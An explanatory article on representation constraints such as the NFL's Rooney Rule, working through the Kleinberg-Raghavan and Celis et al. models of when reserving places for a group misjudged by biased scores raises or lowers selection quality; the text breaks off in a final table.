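# Representation constraints in selection from biased data: what they can and cannot recover

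## What is a representation constraint, and what does biased data do to a selection?

A representation constraint is a rule that reserves a minimum number of places in a selection for members of a particular group. Employers apply such rules to interview shortlists, and some primary elections use them. The same mathematics applies to search engines choosing which pages to show and recommender systems choosing products, and much of the theory comes from computer science.

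People usually defend these rules as fair to the group. Since 2018, theoretical work has examined another defence, that they can improve the selection itself. A committee chooses from scores, votes or past records, and if those understate one group's merit, it will pass over some of that group's strongest candidates. A reserved place may then go to someone better than the person who would otherwise have got it. Whether it does depends on how the data are biased and how many places the rule reserves.

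The best-known example is the National Football League's (NFL) "Rooney Rule". In December 2002 a committee of club owners, chaired by Dan Rooney of the Pittsburgh Steelers, recommended that every team with a head coaching vacancy interview at least one minority candidate. Teams began to apply the rule in 2003, according to Greenberg and Brenk, and the NFL's *The Rooney Rule* also gives 2003 as the year of adoption. Businesses copied it, and *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) lists Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and Pinterest among the adopters.

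Some of that spread has since reversed. In January 2025, Meta ended its "diverse slate approach" (Axios, *Meta kills DEI programs*, 2025), under which it considered a diverse pool of candidates for every opening (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). In July 2025, the US Attorney General issued guidance for recipients of federal funding that treats diverse-slate requirements as presumptively unlawful, according to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury. The NFL has kept its rule and now asks for two such interviews for head coach, general manager and coordinator posts, but Florida's attorney general subpoenaed the league over the rule in May 2026 (Maaddi, *Florida attorney general issues investigative subpoena to the NFL*, 2026).

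### The model

Suppose that *m* candidates compete for *k* places. Each candidate has a true score, the value they would contribute if selected, which the literature calls "latent utility" or "potential". Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest lifetime citations as a stand-in for a professor's true score and revenue brought to the firm for an executive's, though they concede that any such number is imperfect. The selector cannot see the true score and has only an estimate of it, the observed score. The natural procedure is to take the *k* candidates with the highest observed scores.

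The candidates fall into two groups. The selector judges group A correctly and marks group B down:

- observed score of a group A candidate = true score
- observed score of a group B candidate = θ × true score

The bias factor θ lies between 0 and 1, where 1 means no bias. At θ = 1/2, a candidate from group B has to be twice as good as one from group A to look equal. According to Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020), in *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, some studies have found roughly this handicap for women in managerial jobs. Kleinberg and Raghavan, who proposed the model, divide by a number β greater than 1, so θ = 1/β. They chose a multiplicative penalty because it fits data from experiments on human evaluators reasonably well.

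A representation constraint with minimum ℓ requires that at least ℓ of the *k* selected candidates come from group B. *Subset Selection Based On Multiple Rankings in the Presence of Bias* (Boehmer, Celis and colleagues, 2023) writes this as |S ∩ B| ≥ ℓ, where S is the set of people selected. The selector still maximizes the total observed score, by giving ℓ places to the group B candidates with the highest observed scores and the rest to the highest-scoring candidates who remain. The Rooney Rule is this constraint with ℓ = 1, applied to a shortlist.

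The quality ratio is the total true score of the selection made divided by the total true score of the best possible selection. It measures the damage from bias and how much of that damage a minimum repairs. It equals 1 when the selector has done as well as anyone could with full knowledge.

### Six candidates for three places

Let group A have true scores of 10, 8 and 6, and group B true scores of 9, 7 and 5. There are three places to fill. The best selection is 10, 9 and 8, which total 27. But with θ = 1/2, the selector sees group B's scores as 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5, and so takes all of group A, for a true total of 24. Reserving places for group B changes the outcome as follows.

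| Minimum from group B | True scores of those selected | Total the selector sees | True total | Quality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 8, 6 | 24 | 24 | 0.89 |
| One | 10, 8, 9 | 22.5 | 27 | 1.00 |
| Two | 10, 9, 7 | 18 | 26 | 0.96 |
| Three | 9, 7, 5 | 10.5 | 21 | 0.78 |

A minimum of one recovers everything lost to the bias. A minimum of two is slightly too high but still gives a better selection than no minimum. A minimum of three causes a larger loss than the bias did.

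The rule works here because the bias shrinks every group B score by the same factor, which preserves the order within the group. The selector misjudges how group B compares with group A but still ranks the 9 above the 7, so a place that must go to group B goes to its best candidate.

The observed total falls with every increase in the minimum. The constraint appears to lose 1.5 points, when it actually gains 3. A selector who trusts the observed scores will therefore never see a reason in them to adopt it.

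Group B's best candidate drops out of the top three only when 9θ falls below 6, that is, when θ is less than 2/3. Group B then has no places left to lose, so a smaller θ doesn't reduce the selection's value below 24. A minimum of one restores the value to 27 at any θ above zero. Because the minimum works without an estimate of θ, it has an advantage over correcting the scores by dividing group B's by θ. That correction would work perfectly if the selector knew θ and were willing to apply it, but Kleinberg and Raghavan start from the premise that committees are either unwilling or unable to do so, and Celis and colleagues cite evidence that training evaluators out of their biases has had limited success. A minimum does require a record of who belongs to group B. Boehmer and colleagues note that such records exist in settings like elections but may be missing or expensive in others, such as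 web search.

The example also favours the constraint. If group B's true scores were 5, 4 and 3 instead, group A's three candidates would be the best available, and requiring at least one candidate from group B would replace the 6 with the 5, lowering the total from 24 to 23. Critics of the Rooney Rule worry about this case. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's account, critics argue that a shortlist drawn entirely from the majority may simply contain the strongest people, especially where the other group has few candidates, and that a rule that brings in weaker candidates could reinforce the stereotype it was meant to weaken. An organisation has to adopt the rule before it knows which case it is in, so Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem concerns the expected change in the total true score, averaged over the candidates who might apply.

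### How large the minimum should be

In the example the right minimum was one, but finding it required knowing the true scores. A selector who does not know them usually relies on a rule of thumb called the proportional minimum, which reserves for group B the same share of places as its share of the candidates. If *m*<sub>B</sub> of the *m* candidates belong to group B, the minimum is *k* × *m*<sub>B</sub> / *m*.

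The case for the proportional minimum depends on the assumption that every candidate's true score is an independent draw from one distribution, the same for both groups. Group membership then carries no information about where a person stands in the true order, so each of the top *k* positions has a chance of *m*<sub>B</sub> / *m* of belonging to group B, and the expected number of group B candidates in the best selection equals the proportional minimum. Celis and colleagues prove this for any continuous distribution. Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that the groups have the same distribution of true scores, on the grounds that in many settings the real differences between groups appear small next to the effects of bias, and that any analysis should begin with equal groups. If the groups do differ, the proportional minimum may reserve too many places or too few.

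When there are few places, rounding the minimum can also change the result. Group B makes up half of the six candidates, so with three places its proportional minimum is 1.5. Rounding down gives a selection worth 27, and rounding up gives one worth 26. With four places the minimum is two, which happens to produce the best selection of 10, 9, 8 and 7, worth 34. Without the constraint, the biased selector would take 10, 8, 6 and 9, worth 33.

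A closely related condition, demographic parity, holds when the selector picks each group at the same rate, so that if a quarter of group A gets in, a quarter of group B does too. *Matchings Under Biased and Correlated Evaluations* (2025) measures the distance from parity with a representation ratio, which is the selection rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the advantaged group, so parity is a ratio of 1. A selection that gives group B exactly its proportional minimum satisfies parity, but the minimum is only a floor, and group B may take more places if its observed scores are high enough. The best selection does not always satisfy parity either. With three places in the example, it contains two of group A's three candidates and one of group B's three, a ratio of 1/2.

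Papers on parity often report a "price of fairness", which is easy to confuse with the quality ratio. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025) calculates it by dividing the utility of the best policy that satisfies parity by the utility of the best policy free to ignore it. This ratio cannot exceed 1, because a restriction cannot improve on the best unrestricted policy. For bias factors between 0.7 and 1, the paper found that requiring parity reduced utility only slightly, even though the unrestricted policy missed parity by a considerable margin. The quality ratio compares a selection with what a selector who knew the true scores could have achieved, so a constraint on a biased selector can raise it.

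Rankings need a stricter form of the rule because a recruiter reading down a list of applicants gives most attention to the top. A minimum for the whole list would not help group B if all its members were at the bottom. Celis and colleagues therefore set a minimum number of group B members for every prefix of the ranking, meaning the top two, the top three, and so on. They calculate a ranking's value by multiplying each person's true score by a weight that decreases down the list, then adding up the results.

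Suppose all six candidates are ranked and each position is weighted by one divided by its number, one of the weightings the paper mentions. The biased ranking has true scores of 10, 8, 6, 9, 7, 5 and is worth about 20.5. If at least half of every prefix, rounded down, must come from group B, the second position goes to the 9, the fourth to the 7 and the last to the 5. This restores the true order of 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, which is worth 20.95. The gain is small because the full list contains the same people either way. For a recruiter who reads only the first three names, the total true score still rises from 24 to 27, as before.

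### Fairness and correction

The committee behind the Rooney Rule gave two reasons for it. In a memorandum to the owners, which Greenberg and Brenk quote, the committee wrote of hiring in ways that "will lead to better decisions and enhance opportunities for well-qualified coaches". These two aims may well go together, but each needs its own argument.

Someone who values fairness to the group as an end can support a minimum even if the scores are correct, perhaps because the group is owed redress or because a public body ought to resemble the public. According to Celis and colleagues, most earlier technical work on these constraints takes the fairness goal as given, treats the scores as correct, and looks for fast ways to find a good selection that meets the goal. When the scores are correct, a minimum can never raise the total, but a defender of fairness can knowingly accept a lower one.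 If θ were 1 in the example, the selector would reach 27 without a minimum. A minimum of two would lower that total by 1 point, and a minimum of three would lower it by 6.

The argument from correction depends on the scores being wrong, but it supports a stronger conclusion. If it is right, the constraint will raise the total true score, which the selector was already trying to maximise. Even a selector who does not care about group B's share of the places can therefore judge the constraint by that total, and should drop it if the total falls. This is hard to test in practice because true scores emerge years later, if at all, and usually only for the people who were chosen. Much of the research therefore uses models, or data in which some measure, such as an exam mark, stands in for the true score. The researcher applies a known bias, selects with and without the constraint, and compares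 the totals.

Organisations do not always say which argument they rely on, and the choice can have legal consequences. The NFL used to say on its website that the rule aimed to "increase the number of minorities hired" and that diversity makes for a better organisation. Maaddi reported that the league changed the text after receiving a warning letter from Florida in March 2026. The policy's stated purpose is now to ensure that clubs identify and consider qualified people from a wide range of backgrounds. This is closer to the argument from correction, although the league does not say that clubs had been misjudging anyone.

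### Four ways the data can go wrong

So far, the only fault in the data has been a uniform markdown of group B's scores. This is the easiest fault for a representation constraint to handle, because it doesn't change the ranking within group B.

Scores can also be noisier for one group than for the other, perhaps because evaluators know less about its members' schools or previous employers. Such scores can mislead even if they are right on average. Suppose the selector in the example scores group B's weakest candidate, a 5, as a 9, and its strongest, a 9, as a 5. The selector then takes the 10, the 8 and the supposed 9, for a true total of 23, which is lower than under the uniform markdown. Requiring at least one candidate from group B changes nothing, because the selection already includes one. Kleinberg and Raghavan left this kind of noise as an extension of their model, and Boehmer and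 colleagues point to later work by Emelianov and others that addresses it.

A different problem arises when the records leave people out or label them wrongly. A firm that has rarely hired from group B will have few examples of how its members perform, and past managers may have rated good employees from the group as poor. A scoring system built from those records will reproduce the error. The remedy may then have to change how the system learns, before it produces any scores to select from. Boehmer and colleagues mention work by Blum and Stangl on such biased inputs in classification, the task of sorting cases into categories. Setting a minimum at the final stage also cannot help anyone who is not in the pool.

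Finally, a committee may have too few ballots to tell the candidates apart. A ballot here is one evaluator's ranking of all the candidates. Many committees use rankings because numerical scores take more effort to collect and one evaluator's 7 may be another's 9. If only first choices count and 18 of 20 ballots put the same candidate first, just two ballots are left to separate everyone else. The second-best candidate might then receive no votes even if the evaluators are unbiased. A minimum for group B would reserve a place, but the committee would have no reliable way to decide who in the group should get it. More ballots help, but Boehmer and colleagues show that the number needed varies enormously with the counting method.

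## When does reserving one place raise the quality of a shortlist?

One reserved place raised the total in the six-candidate example, but lowered it when group B's true scores were only 5, 4 and 3. Kleinberg and Raghavan worked out when the Rooney Rule can be expected to help. The answer depends on four things an employer might know or estimate before anyone applies: the committee's bias, the relative size of group B, how unequal true scores tend to be, and the number of places.

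### The assumptions

Every candidate's true score Z is an independent draw from the same power law, a distribution in which a few people are worth far more than everyone else:

Pr[Z ≥ *t*] = *t*<sup>−(1+δ)</sup> for *t* ≥ 1

The parameter δ, which must be positive, controls how common very high true scores are. With δ = 1, one candidate in 100 has a true score of at least 10. With δ = 3, one in 10,000 does. Kleinberg and Raghavan chose this family because empirical work has found that output in many creative professions, measured for example by lifetime citations or performers' sales, roughly follows a power law with a small δ.

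Group B has α times as many candidates as group A, where α is at most 1. If α = 0.3, group B has 30 candidates for every 100 in group A and makes up 23% of the pool. The committee multiplies group B's scores by θ, as before. If scores follow a power law and the pool is large, a fixed deduction would hardly matter among the very high scorers who compete for places, while a penalty that grows faster than the score would exclude group B altogether.

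The committee fills *k* places, at least two. The model stops there and includes neither the interviews nor the final hire.

### The exchange the rule forces

If the committee's own top *k* already includes someone from group B, the rule changes nothing. Otherwise the committee must drop its lowest-ranked choice, who comes from group A, and add the best candidate from group B. The rule therefore raises the shortlist's quality if the person added is better, on average, than the person dropped.

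How good the rule looks depends on which average is used. With two places, groups of equal size and δ = 1, the best candidate in group B has the same expected true score, across all pools, as the best in group A, and twice that of group A's second-best. This comparison makes the rule look excellent at any level of bias, even when there is none.

But the rule only acts in pools where the committee has passed over group B's best candidate, and that is evidence about the candidate. At θ = 1/2, anyone from group B who is more than twice as good as group A's second-best gets onto the shortlist unaided. The rule can take no credit for them, and in a power law such stars account for much of the average. Kleinberg and Raghavan therefore compare the two expected scores conditional on this event:

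θ × (true score of group B's best) < true score of group A's *k*th-best

In the example, this condition cuts the ratio between the two expected scores from 2 to about 1.05.

### The threshold for two places

That conditional ratio is the paper's threshold function, φ. In a large pool it equals the expected true score of the person added divided by that of the person dropped, so the rule raises the expected total exactly when φ is greater than 1. For two places, the formula is easier to read in pieces:

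- *r* = δ / (1 + δ)
- *c* = αθ<sup>1+δ</sup>
- *s*<sub>B</sub> = 1 − (1 + 1/*c*)<sup>−*r*</sup> × (1 + *r*/(1 + *c*))
- *s*<sub>A</sub> = (1 + *c*)<sup>−(1+*r*)</sup>
- φ = (α<sup>1/(1+δ)</sup> × *s*<sub>B</sub>) / (*r* × *s*<sub>A</sub>)

Two of these terms depend only on the candidate pool, not on the committee. Both are expressed as fractions of the expected score of group A's best candidate. The expected score of group B's best candidate is α<sup>1/(1+δ)</sup>, which falls as group B gets smaller. The expected score of group A's second-best candidate is *r*, which is one-half when δ = 1 and three-quarters when δ = 3.

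Among very high scores, multiplying group B's scores by θ has the same effect on what the committee sees as shrinking group B from α times the size of group A to *c* times its size. If the groups are equal in size, δ = 1 and θ = 1/2, then *c* is 1/4, so group B competes as if it had a quarter of its members. Each of the two places then goes to group A with probability 1/(1 + *c*), or 80%, and both go to group A 64% of the time.

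The last two terms apply the condition. The term *s*<sub>B</sub> is the share of the expected score of group B's best candidate that comes from pools in which the committee passes that candidate over, and *s*<sub>A</sub> is the share of group A's second-best candidate's expected score that comes from those same pools. In the same example, *s*<sub>B</sub> is 0.374 and *s*<sub>A</sub> is 0.716, so φ = 0.374 / (0.5 × 0.716), or about 1.05, which means the rule helps only slightly.

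If group B is smaller, with α = 0.3, its best candidate is worth only 0.548 on average. Then *c* is 0.075, *s*<sub>B</sub> is 0.613 and *s*<sub>A</sub> is 0.897, so φ is about 0.75. On average, the person the rule brings in is worth about a quarter less than the person they replace.

Kleinberg and Raghavan also give the probability that an exchange forced by the rule helps, which is 1 − ((1 + *c*)/(1 + α))<sup>*k*</sup>. They do not report quality ratios, but their model implies them. For two places and δ = 1, the results are as follows.

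| α | θ | φ | Rule changes the shortlist | Exchange helps | Quality ratio without rule | Quality ratio with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.05 | 64% | 61% | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 87% | 32% | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 1 | near 0 | 2.00 | 100% | 75% | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | near 0 | 1.10 | 100% | 41% | 0.88 | 0.90 |

With equal groups and extreme bias, the rule recovers most of what the committee loses. At θ = 1/2 it recovers little, because the committee already finds the strongest people in group B. In the second row, the bias lowers the total by less than 3% of the best possible total, and the rule lowers it further, by more than twice as much as the bias does.

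In the last row, the exchange helps only 41% of the time, but it raises the shortlist's expected quality because the gains are large enough to outweigh the more frequent losses. Under extreme bias and with two places, an exchange is more likely than not to help only if α is at least √2 − 1 (about 0.41), whatever the value of δ. An employer who hires once and wants a better-than-even chance of a stronger shortlist may therefore reject a rule that an employer who hires hundreds of times should adopt.

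### How much bias it takes

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for two places φ rises as the bias gets worse. So for any α and δ, the rule switches at most once as the bias worsens, from harmful to helpful. With equal groups and δ = 1, the switch comes at θ ≈ 0.54. Some studies found a handicap of roughly one half for women in managerial jobs, which would be just severe enough for the rule to help.

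With α = 0.3, the rule lowers the shortlist's quality unless θ is below about 0.11. At that level of bias, a candidate from group B would have to be nine times as good as one from group A to look equal. Bias that severe would be easy to notice, and a committee that showed it would probably need other remedies besides a shortlist rule.

It is not obvious that there is a single switching point, because when the comparison is biased against group B, a tougher standard can lower the average quality of the group B candidates who meet it. In one of the paper's examples, two university departments each interview one candidate from each group every year, and every candidate's true score is equally likely to be 1, 5, 9 or 13. One department hires the group B candidate only if that person is more than twice as good as the other, and its group B hires average 10. The other department requires more than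 three times as good, and its group B hires average only 9, because it rejects a candidate who scores 13 when the other candidate scores 5. Kleinberg and Raghavan therefore had to prove that this effect does not rule out a single threshold when scores follow a power law.

### When no amount of bias is enough

The effect of ever-worse bias has a ceiling. As θ approaches 0, so does *c*, and both *s*<sub>B</sub> and *s*<sub>A</sub> approach 1. The committee now passes over everyone in group B regardless of merit, so its decision carries no information about them, and φ becomes a comparison of unconditional averages:

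φ → α<sup>1/(1+δ)</sup> / *r*

With α = 0.3 and δ = 1, this limit is 0.548 / 0.5, or 1.10. That is barely above 1, which is why the rule needs such severe bias before it raises the expected total. With α = 0.3 and δ = 3, the limit is 0.740 / 0.75, or 0.99. Since φ only rises towards its limit, φ never reaches 1, and the rule lowers the expected total at every level of bias. Even a committee that ignores group B completely does slightly better, on average, with group A's second-best candidate than with group B's best.

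Setting the limit above 1 gives the smallest group for which a reserved place can ever pay on a shortlist of two:

α > (δ / (1 + δ))<sup>1+δ</sup>

For the rule to be worthwhile, group B must be more than about 7% of the size of group A when δ = 0.1, 25% when δ = 1, and about 32% when δ = 3. This minimum approaches 1/e, about 37%, as δ grows. So if group B is at least 37% of the size of group A, severe enough bias makes the rule worthwhile for any δ.

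That last figure is surprising, because even half of group A is far larger than group B. If a committee splits group A at random into two halves and shortlists the best of each, each winner should be at least as good on average as group B's best. Kleinberg and Raghavan explain that reserving a place for group B can still help because it replaces only the weaker of the two winners. When δ is small, the top candidate in a group tends to be far ahead of the runner-up, and even a small group has a fair chance of producing someone better than a large group's runner-up.

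### Rare stars can help or hurt

A smaller δ favours the rule when the bias is extreme, but not always when it is moderate. With moderate bias, multiplying some scores by θ seldom changes their order if the true scores are very far apart, so the committee is usually right when it passes over group B's best candidate.

With α = 0.3 and θ = 0.1, φ is 0.98 for δ = 0.5, 1.01 for δ = 1 and 0.99 for δ = 3, so the rule raises quality in the middle of the range but not at either end. With equal groups, severe enough bias always makes the rule raise quality, so only the opposing effect matters in practice. The rule's effect then switches at a θ of about 0.43 for δ = 0.5, 0.54 for δ = 1 and 0.74 for δ = 3. This is awkward for the rule's supporters, because the professions Kleinberg and Raghavan have in mind have small δ, where a moderately biased committee does least damage.

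### More places and smaller pools

Reserving one place is more likely to raise quality when the shortlist is longer. Kleinberg and Raghavan derive a version of φ for shortlists whose length is at most of the order of the logarithm of the pool size, and prove that it rises with each place added. If reserving one place raises the quality of a shortlist of two, it also raises the quality of a shortlist of three, because the person displaced is then group A's third-best candidate rather than its second-best, so the shortlist loses less by excluding them.

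For α = 0.3, δ = 1 and θ = 1/2, φ is 0.75 with two places, 0.92 with three and 1.04 with four, so the rule makes a shortlist of two considerably worse but a shortlist of four slightly better. At α = 0.3 and δ = 3, no amount of bias makes the rule improve a shortlist of two, but severe enough bias makes it improve a shortlist of three. This is because group A's third-best candidate is worth on average 0.66 of that group's best, less than the 0.74 for group B's best. These results concern a minimum of one, and Kleinberg and Raghavan leave open which larger minimum would be best.

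The formulas are exact only in the limit of very large pools, but they become accurate quickly as the pool grows. The proof bounds the relative error by a multiple of (ln *m*<sub>A</sub>)² / *m*<sub>A</sub>, where *m*<sub>A</sub> is the number of candidates in group A. According to Kleinberg and Raghavan, the error in practice is around 1% once group A has 50 candidates, for reasonable values of the other parameters. An error of that size is small enough to trust a φ of 0.75 but too large to distinguish 1.01 from 0.99. The theorem gives no guarantee for a post with a handful of applicants.

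### When nobody can be a star

The last part of the paper covers true scores with a fixed maximum, such as a candidate's percentile in the whole population, which suits jobs that limit how much any one person can contribute. The case for the rule is much stronger here. With two places and equal groups, the rule raises the expected total in every large enough pool, for almost any form of bias. The bias only has to keep group B's observed scores below some level short of the maximum.

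This is because the top candidates of both groups in a large pool score close to the maximum, so even a small bias will almost certainly make group A's second-best candidate look better than anyone from group B. The committee's decision therefore reveals almost nothing about group B's best candidate, and the unconditional comparison applies, in which the best of one group beats the second-best of an equally large group. The proof shows that the gain in these typical pools outweighs any loss in the rare pools where one group has few high scorers.

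If true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each group has 50 candidates and θ is 0.9, the committee passes over group B's best candidate about 98% of the time, and the rule raises the expected total. If scores instead follow a power law with δ = 1, the same bias and equal groups give a φ of 0.71, so the rule lowers the expected total. An employer who knows the committee's bias exactly could therefore still be wrong about whether the rule helps if they misjudge the distribution of talent.

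The gain is small, however, because the two candidates in the exchange have expected scores of about 0.98 and 0.96, so the total rises by about 1%. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem proves that a large enough pool exists but gives no general formula for its size, and it covers only groups of equal size.

### When the critics are right

Under a power law, the Rooney Rule weakens shortlists for a wide range of parameters, as its critics fear. This is clearest when bias is mild. With equal groups, two places and δ = 1, φ is 0.78 at θ = 0.8 and 0.66 with no bias. According to *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020), the rule helps, roughly, when the bias is large. That is a reasonable guide for groups of similar size, but large bias is not sufficient when group B is small.

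The critics' stronger point is that group B may have too few candidates. If δ = 1 and group B is less than a quarter of the size of group A, reserving a place does not raise the expected quality of a shortlist of two, however prejudiced the committee. The rule may not help longer shortlists either. When group B is a tenth of the size of group A and θ is 1/2, it raises expected quality only once the shortlist has nine places. An employer in this position might do better to recruit more applicants from group B first, since a larger α raises the expected quality of the person the rule brings in.

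Supporters of the rule have the better case when the groups are of similar size, the bias is severe or the shortlist is long, or when talent has a ceiling and the pool is large. These conditions don't settle whether a particular employer should adopt the rule, because θ and δ are hard to measure. However, Kleinberg and Raghavan show how to estimate the bias from past hires if δ is known.

A better shortlist may also fail to produce a better hire. In *Why the Rooney Rule Fumbles*, Farajollahzadeh, Lee and colleagues study a model with an interview stage and no prejudice. The two groups are equal in size and ability, but one group's scores before the interview are less informative and its interviews are more informative. Even if the firm interviews equal numbers from each group, it hires fewer people from that one. When two firms compete and only the more attractive one adopts the rule, the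 total number hired from that group can fall. American Economic Association (2021) describes another model, by Daniel Fershtman and Alessandro Pavan, in which the rule may backfire even though the recruiters are not racist. These models mainly track who gets hired, so they do not contradict a theorem about the total true score of a shortlist, but they weaken the case for treating that total as the final measure of success.

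The NFL's experience gives some reason for the same caution. Farajollahzadeh and colleagues cite analyses of 2015 to 2022, when Black candidates had one in three interviews but got only 8 of 56 jobs. We cannot tell from those figures alone whether clubs chose badly. But the coach Brian Flores, who sued the league in 2022, alleged that the New York Giants had interviewed him for a job that was never really open to him. Rhim, Kahler and Reid (2026) report in *‘I don’t want to be the Rooney’* that more than 20 coaches have since spoken to ESPN about the problems they face. If a club has already made its choice, adding a stronger candidate to the shortlist raises the total in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model but does not change who is hired.

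## How much can a proportional minimum recover?

One reserved place makes little difference to a selection of a hundred people. Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how many places a larger selection should reserve. Two years later, Celis and colleagues answered the question for true scores uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Their proof starts from a minimum that nobody could set in practice, but it shows that a selector can recover almost everything lost to the bias by reserving group B's proportional share, even without knowing θ.

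### The ideal minimum

Suppose an outsider who can see the true scores sets the minimum at the number of group B members in the best selection. The biased selector will then make the best selection. The bias only lowers group B's scores, so the selector never wants more of group B than the best selection contains, and takes exactly the minimum. The bias also preserves the order within group B, as it did in the six-candidate example, so the reserved places go to the members with the highest true scores.

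Celis and colleagues prove this for rankings, for any true scores and any θ strictly between 0 and 1, even when candidates belong to several groups that face bias. For each k, the outsider sets the minimum for the top k positions to the number of group members in the top k of the true ranking.

The argument uses only the order within each group, so the bias need not be multiplicative. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi, 2022) allows any strictly increasing distortion, such as a flat deduction or a penalty that grows with the score. A minimum can also work when the prejudice is deliberate. Celis and colleagues point out that an interviewer who gives one group arbitrarily low scores will defeat any attempt to rescale them, but still has to fill the reserved places. But the interviewer must keep the group's members in the right order. If everyone in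 group B got a zero, the reserved places would go to people picked more or less at random.

The ideal minimum depends on true scores the selector can't see, and no fixed rule can replace it in every case. Celis and colleagues show this with two candidates, one from each group, and a ranking in which first place counts double. One candidate is worth 2 and the other 1, so the one worth 2 should come first. With θ = 1/4, the selector puts the candidate from group A first whichever is worth more. A rule that ignores the true scores either allows this order in both cases or forbids it in both, so in one case it produces a ranking worth 4 instead of 5.

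### How many of group B belong at the top

A rule can still work for typical scores if both groups' scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, which is the assumption behind the proportional minimum. Celis and colleagues compare the true ranking in that case to numbered balls, some painted blue at random to stand for group B. The number of blue balls among the first *k* depends on how many are painted, not on the shape of the score distribution.

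Let N be the number of group B candidates in the true top *k*. Its average is the proportional minimum, *k* × *m*<sub>B</sub> / *m*. The second theorem limits how far N is likely to fall below that average. For *k* smaller than either group and any shortfall *d* of at least 2:

Pr[N ≤ *k* × *m*<sub>B</sub> / *m* − *d*] ≤ exp(−2(*d*² − 1) / (*k* + 1))

(The theorem as printed has *k* in the denominator, but its proof gives *k* + 1. The difference is negligible.)

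With 500 candidates in each group and 100 places, N averages 50. The chance that N is 40 or fewer is at most 14% by the bound, and actually about 2%. The bound is more useful for larger selections. For the chance that N falls short of its average by at least a tenth, the bound is 62% with 100 places, which is hardly informative, but 0.7% with 1,000. In a large selection, the gap between the proportional minimum and the ideal one is therefore nearly always small relative to the number of places.

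The Rooney Rule reserves one place for group B. On a short list, that is often more than the group's proportional share, which helps explain why the rule can do harm. If group B has 30 candidates for every 100 in group A, its proportional share of two places is 0.46, so one reserved place is more than twice its share. In the power-law case with δ = 1 and θ = 1/2, the rule began to help at four places, where the proportional share is 0.92.

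The theorem also gives the expected position of the ℓth-best member of group B in the true ranking, which is ℓ × (1 + *m*<sub>A</sub> / (*m*<sub>B</sub> + 1)). For two groups of 500, that puts group B's best member at about position 2, its second-best at about 4, and so on. This even spacing is why the constraint applies the same share to every prefix.

### The recovery theorem

The third theorem turns this regularity into a statement about quality. It assumes that true scores are uniform between 0 and 1, that each group has at least *k* members, and that group B must fill a share *m*<sub>B</sub> / *m* of every prefix. Let *v*<sub>j</sub> be the weight on position *j* of the ranking. The weights never increase down the list, and they have to satisfy two further conditions:

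- (*v*<sub>1</sub> − *v*<sub>k</sub>) / (*v*<sub>1</sub> + … + *v*<sub>k</sub>) = O(*k*<sup>−ε</sup>) for some ε > 0
- *v*<sub>j</sub> − *v*<sub>j+1</sub> ≥ *v*<sub>j+1</sub> − *v*<sub>j+2</sub> for every position *j*

Here O(…) means "at most some constant times". For any fixed θ between 0 and 1, the expected value of the constrained ranking is then

best expected value × (1 − O(*k*<sup>−ε/2</sup> + *k*<sup>−1</sup>))

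so the shortfall disappears as the number of places grows.

The first condition prevents the top few positions from holding too much of the total weight. It is needed because a minimum can get roughly the right people into roughly the right places but can't ensure that the best person comes first. The second condition requires the weights to fall most steeply at the top. A weight of 1/log(*j* + 1), which is common in evaluating search results, satisfies both conditions, with ε just below 1. A weight of 1/*j*, used earlier to rank the six candidates, fails the first because the ratio shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln *k*. If the order of the selection doesn't matter, all the weights are equal and both conditions hold.

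### 500 candidates from each group

The theorem doesn't supply the constants, so we can't use it to calculate how good the result is for a particular pool. But Celis and colleagues derive approximate totals for an unordered selection. We can use these approximations for a pool with, for example, 500 candidates in each group, 100 places, uniform true scores and θ = 1/2.

About 250 people in group A have true scores above 1/2, and nobody in group B can have an observed score that high. The selector therefore fills all 100 places from group A, for a total true score of about *k*(1 − *k*/(2*m*<sub>A</sub>)) = 100 × 0.9 = 90. With a minimum of 50, the selector takes the best 50 from each group, and the total rises to about *k*(1 − *k*/(2*m*)) = 100 × 0.95 = 95. The best possible selection also totals about 95.

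The exact averages for uniform scores show what happens at other minimums. The best possible total is 94.96.

| Minimum from group B | True total | Quality ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.92 | 0.947 |
| 1 | 90.12 | 0.949 |
| 25 | 93.66 | 0.986 |
| 50 | 94.91 | 0.9995 |
| 75 | 93.66 | 0.986 |
| 100 | 89.92 | 0.947 |

A minimum of 25, half the proportional share, recovers three-quarters of the loss. The first reserved place replaces someone in group A worth about 0.8 with someone in group B worth nearly 1, while the fiftieth exchanges two people who are both worth about 0.9. The true top 100 seldom contains exactly 50 people from group B, but this hardly matters for the same reason. A minimum that is off by *d* places lowers the total value selected by about *d*²/500, which averages less than 0.05.

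For the same reason, the minimum does little harm if the selector is unbiased. A minimum of 50 then lowers the expected total by only about 0.02, compared with a gain of 5 if θ is 1/2. An employer with groups of equal size and this many places could therefore justify the rule on a slight suspicion of bias. This calculation assumes that the two groups have the same distribution of true scores.

The bias lowers the total value of the selected candidates by only about 5%, even though it excludes all of group B, which is half the pool. The best 100 candidates all score above roughly 0.9, and group A's best 100 all score above roughly 0.8, so the selector replaces 50 people with others who are worth about 0.1 less each. A stronger bias can't increase the loss, because group B already loses every place once θ falls below about 0.8.

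More generally, Mehrotra and colleagues point out that when scores are uniform and places are few, even an extremely biased selector chooses people with scores close to the maximum. With 10 places instead of 100, the loss is about half a percent, but with 250 places and θ still at 1/2, it is 14%. Many real selection processes are not very selective. Mehrotra and colleagues note that most US undergraduate programmes admit between 40% and 80% of their applicants.

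### Thicker tails

The maximum score of 1 also keeps the loss small. Under the power law with δ = 1, by contrast, the best of 500 people in group B has an expected true score of about 40. If the selector ignores group B completely, that group's 50 places go to people in group A with true scores between about 2 and 3.

The table shows approximate quality ratios when no minimum applies, for the same two groups of 500 and the same 100 places. The power-law figures come from the model's formulas for large pools.

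| θ | Uniform scores | Power law, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
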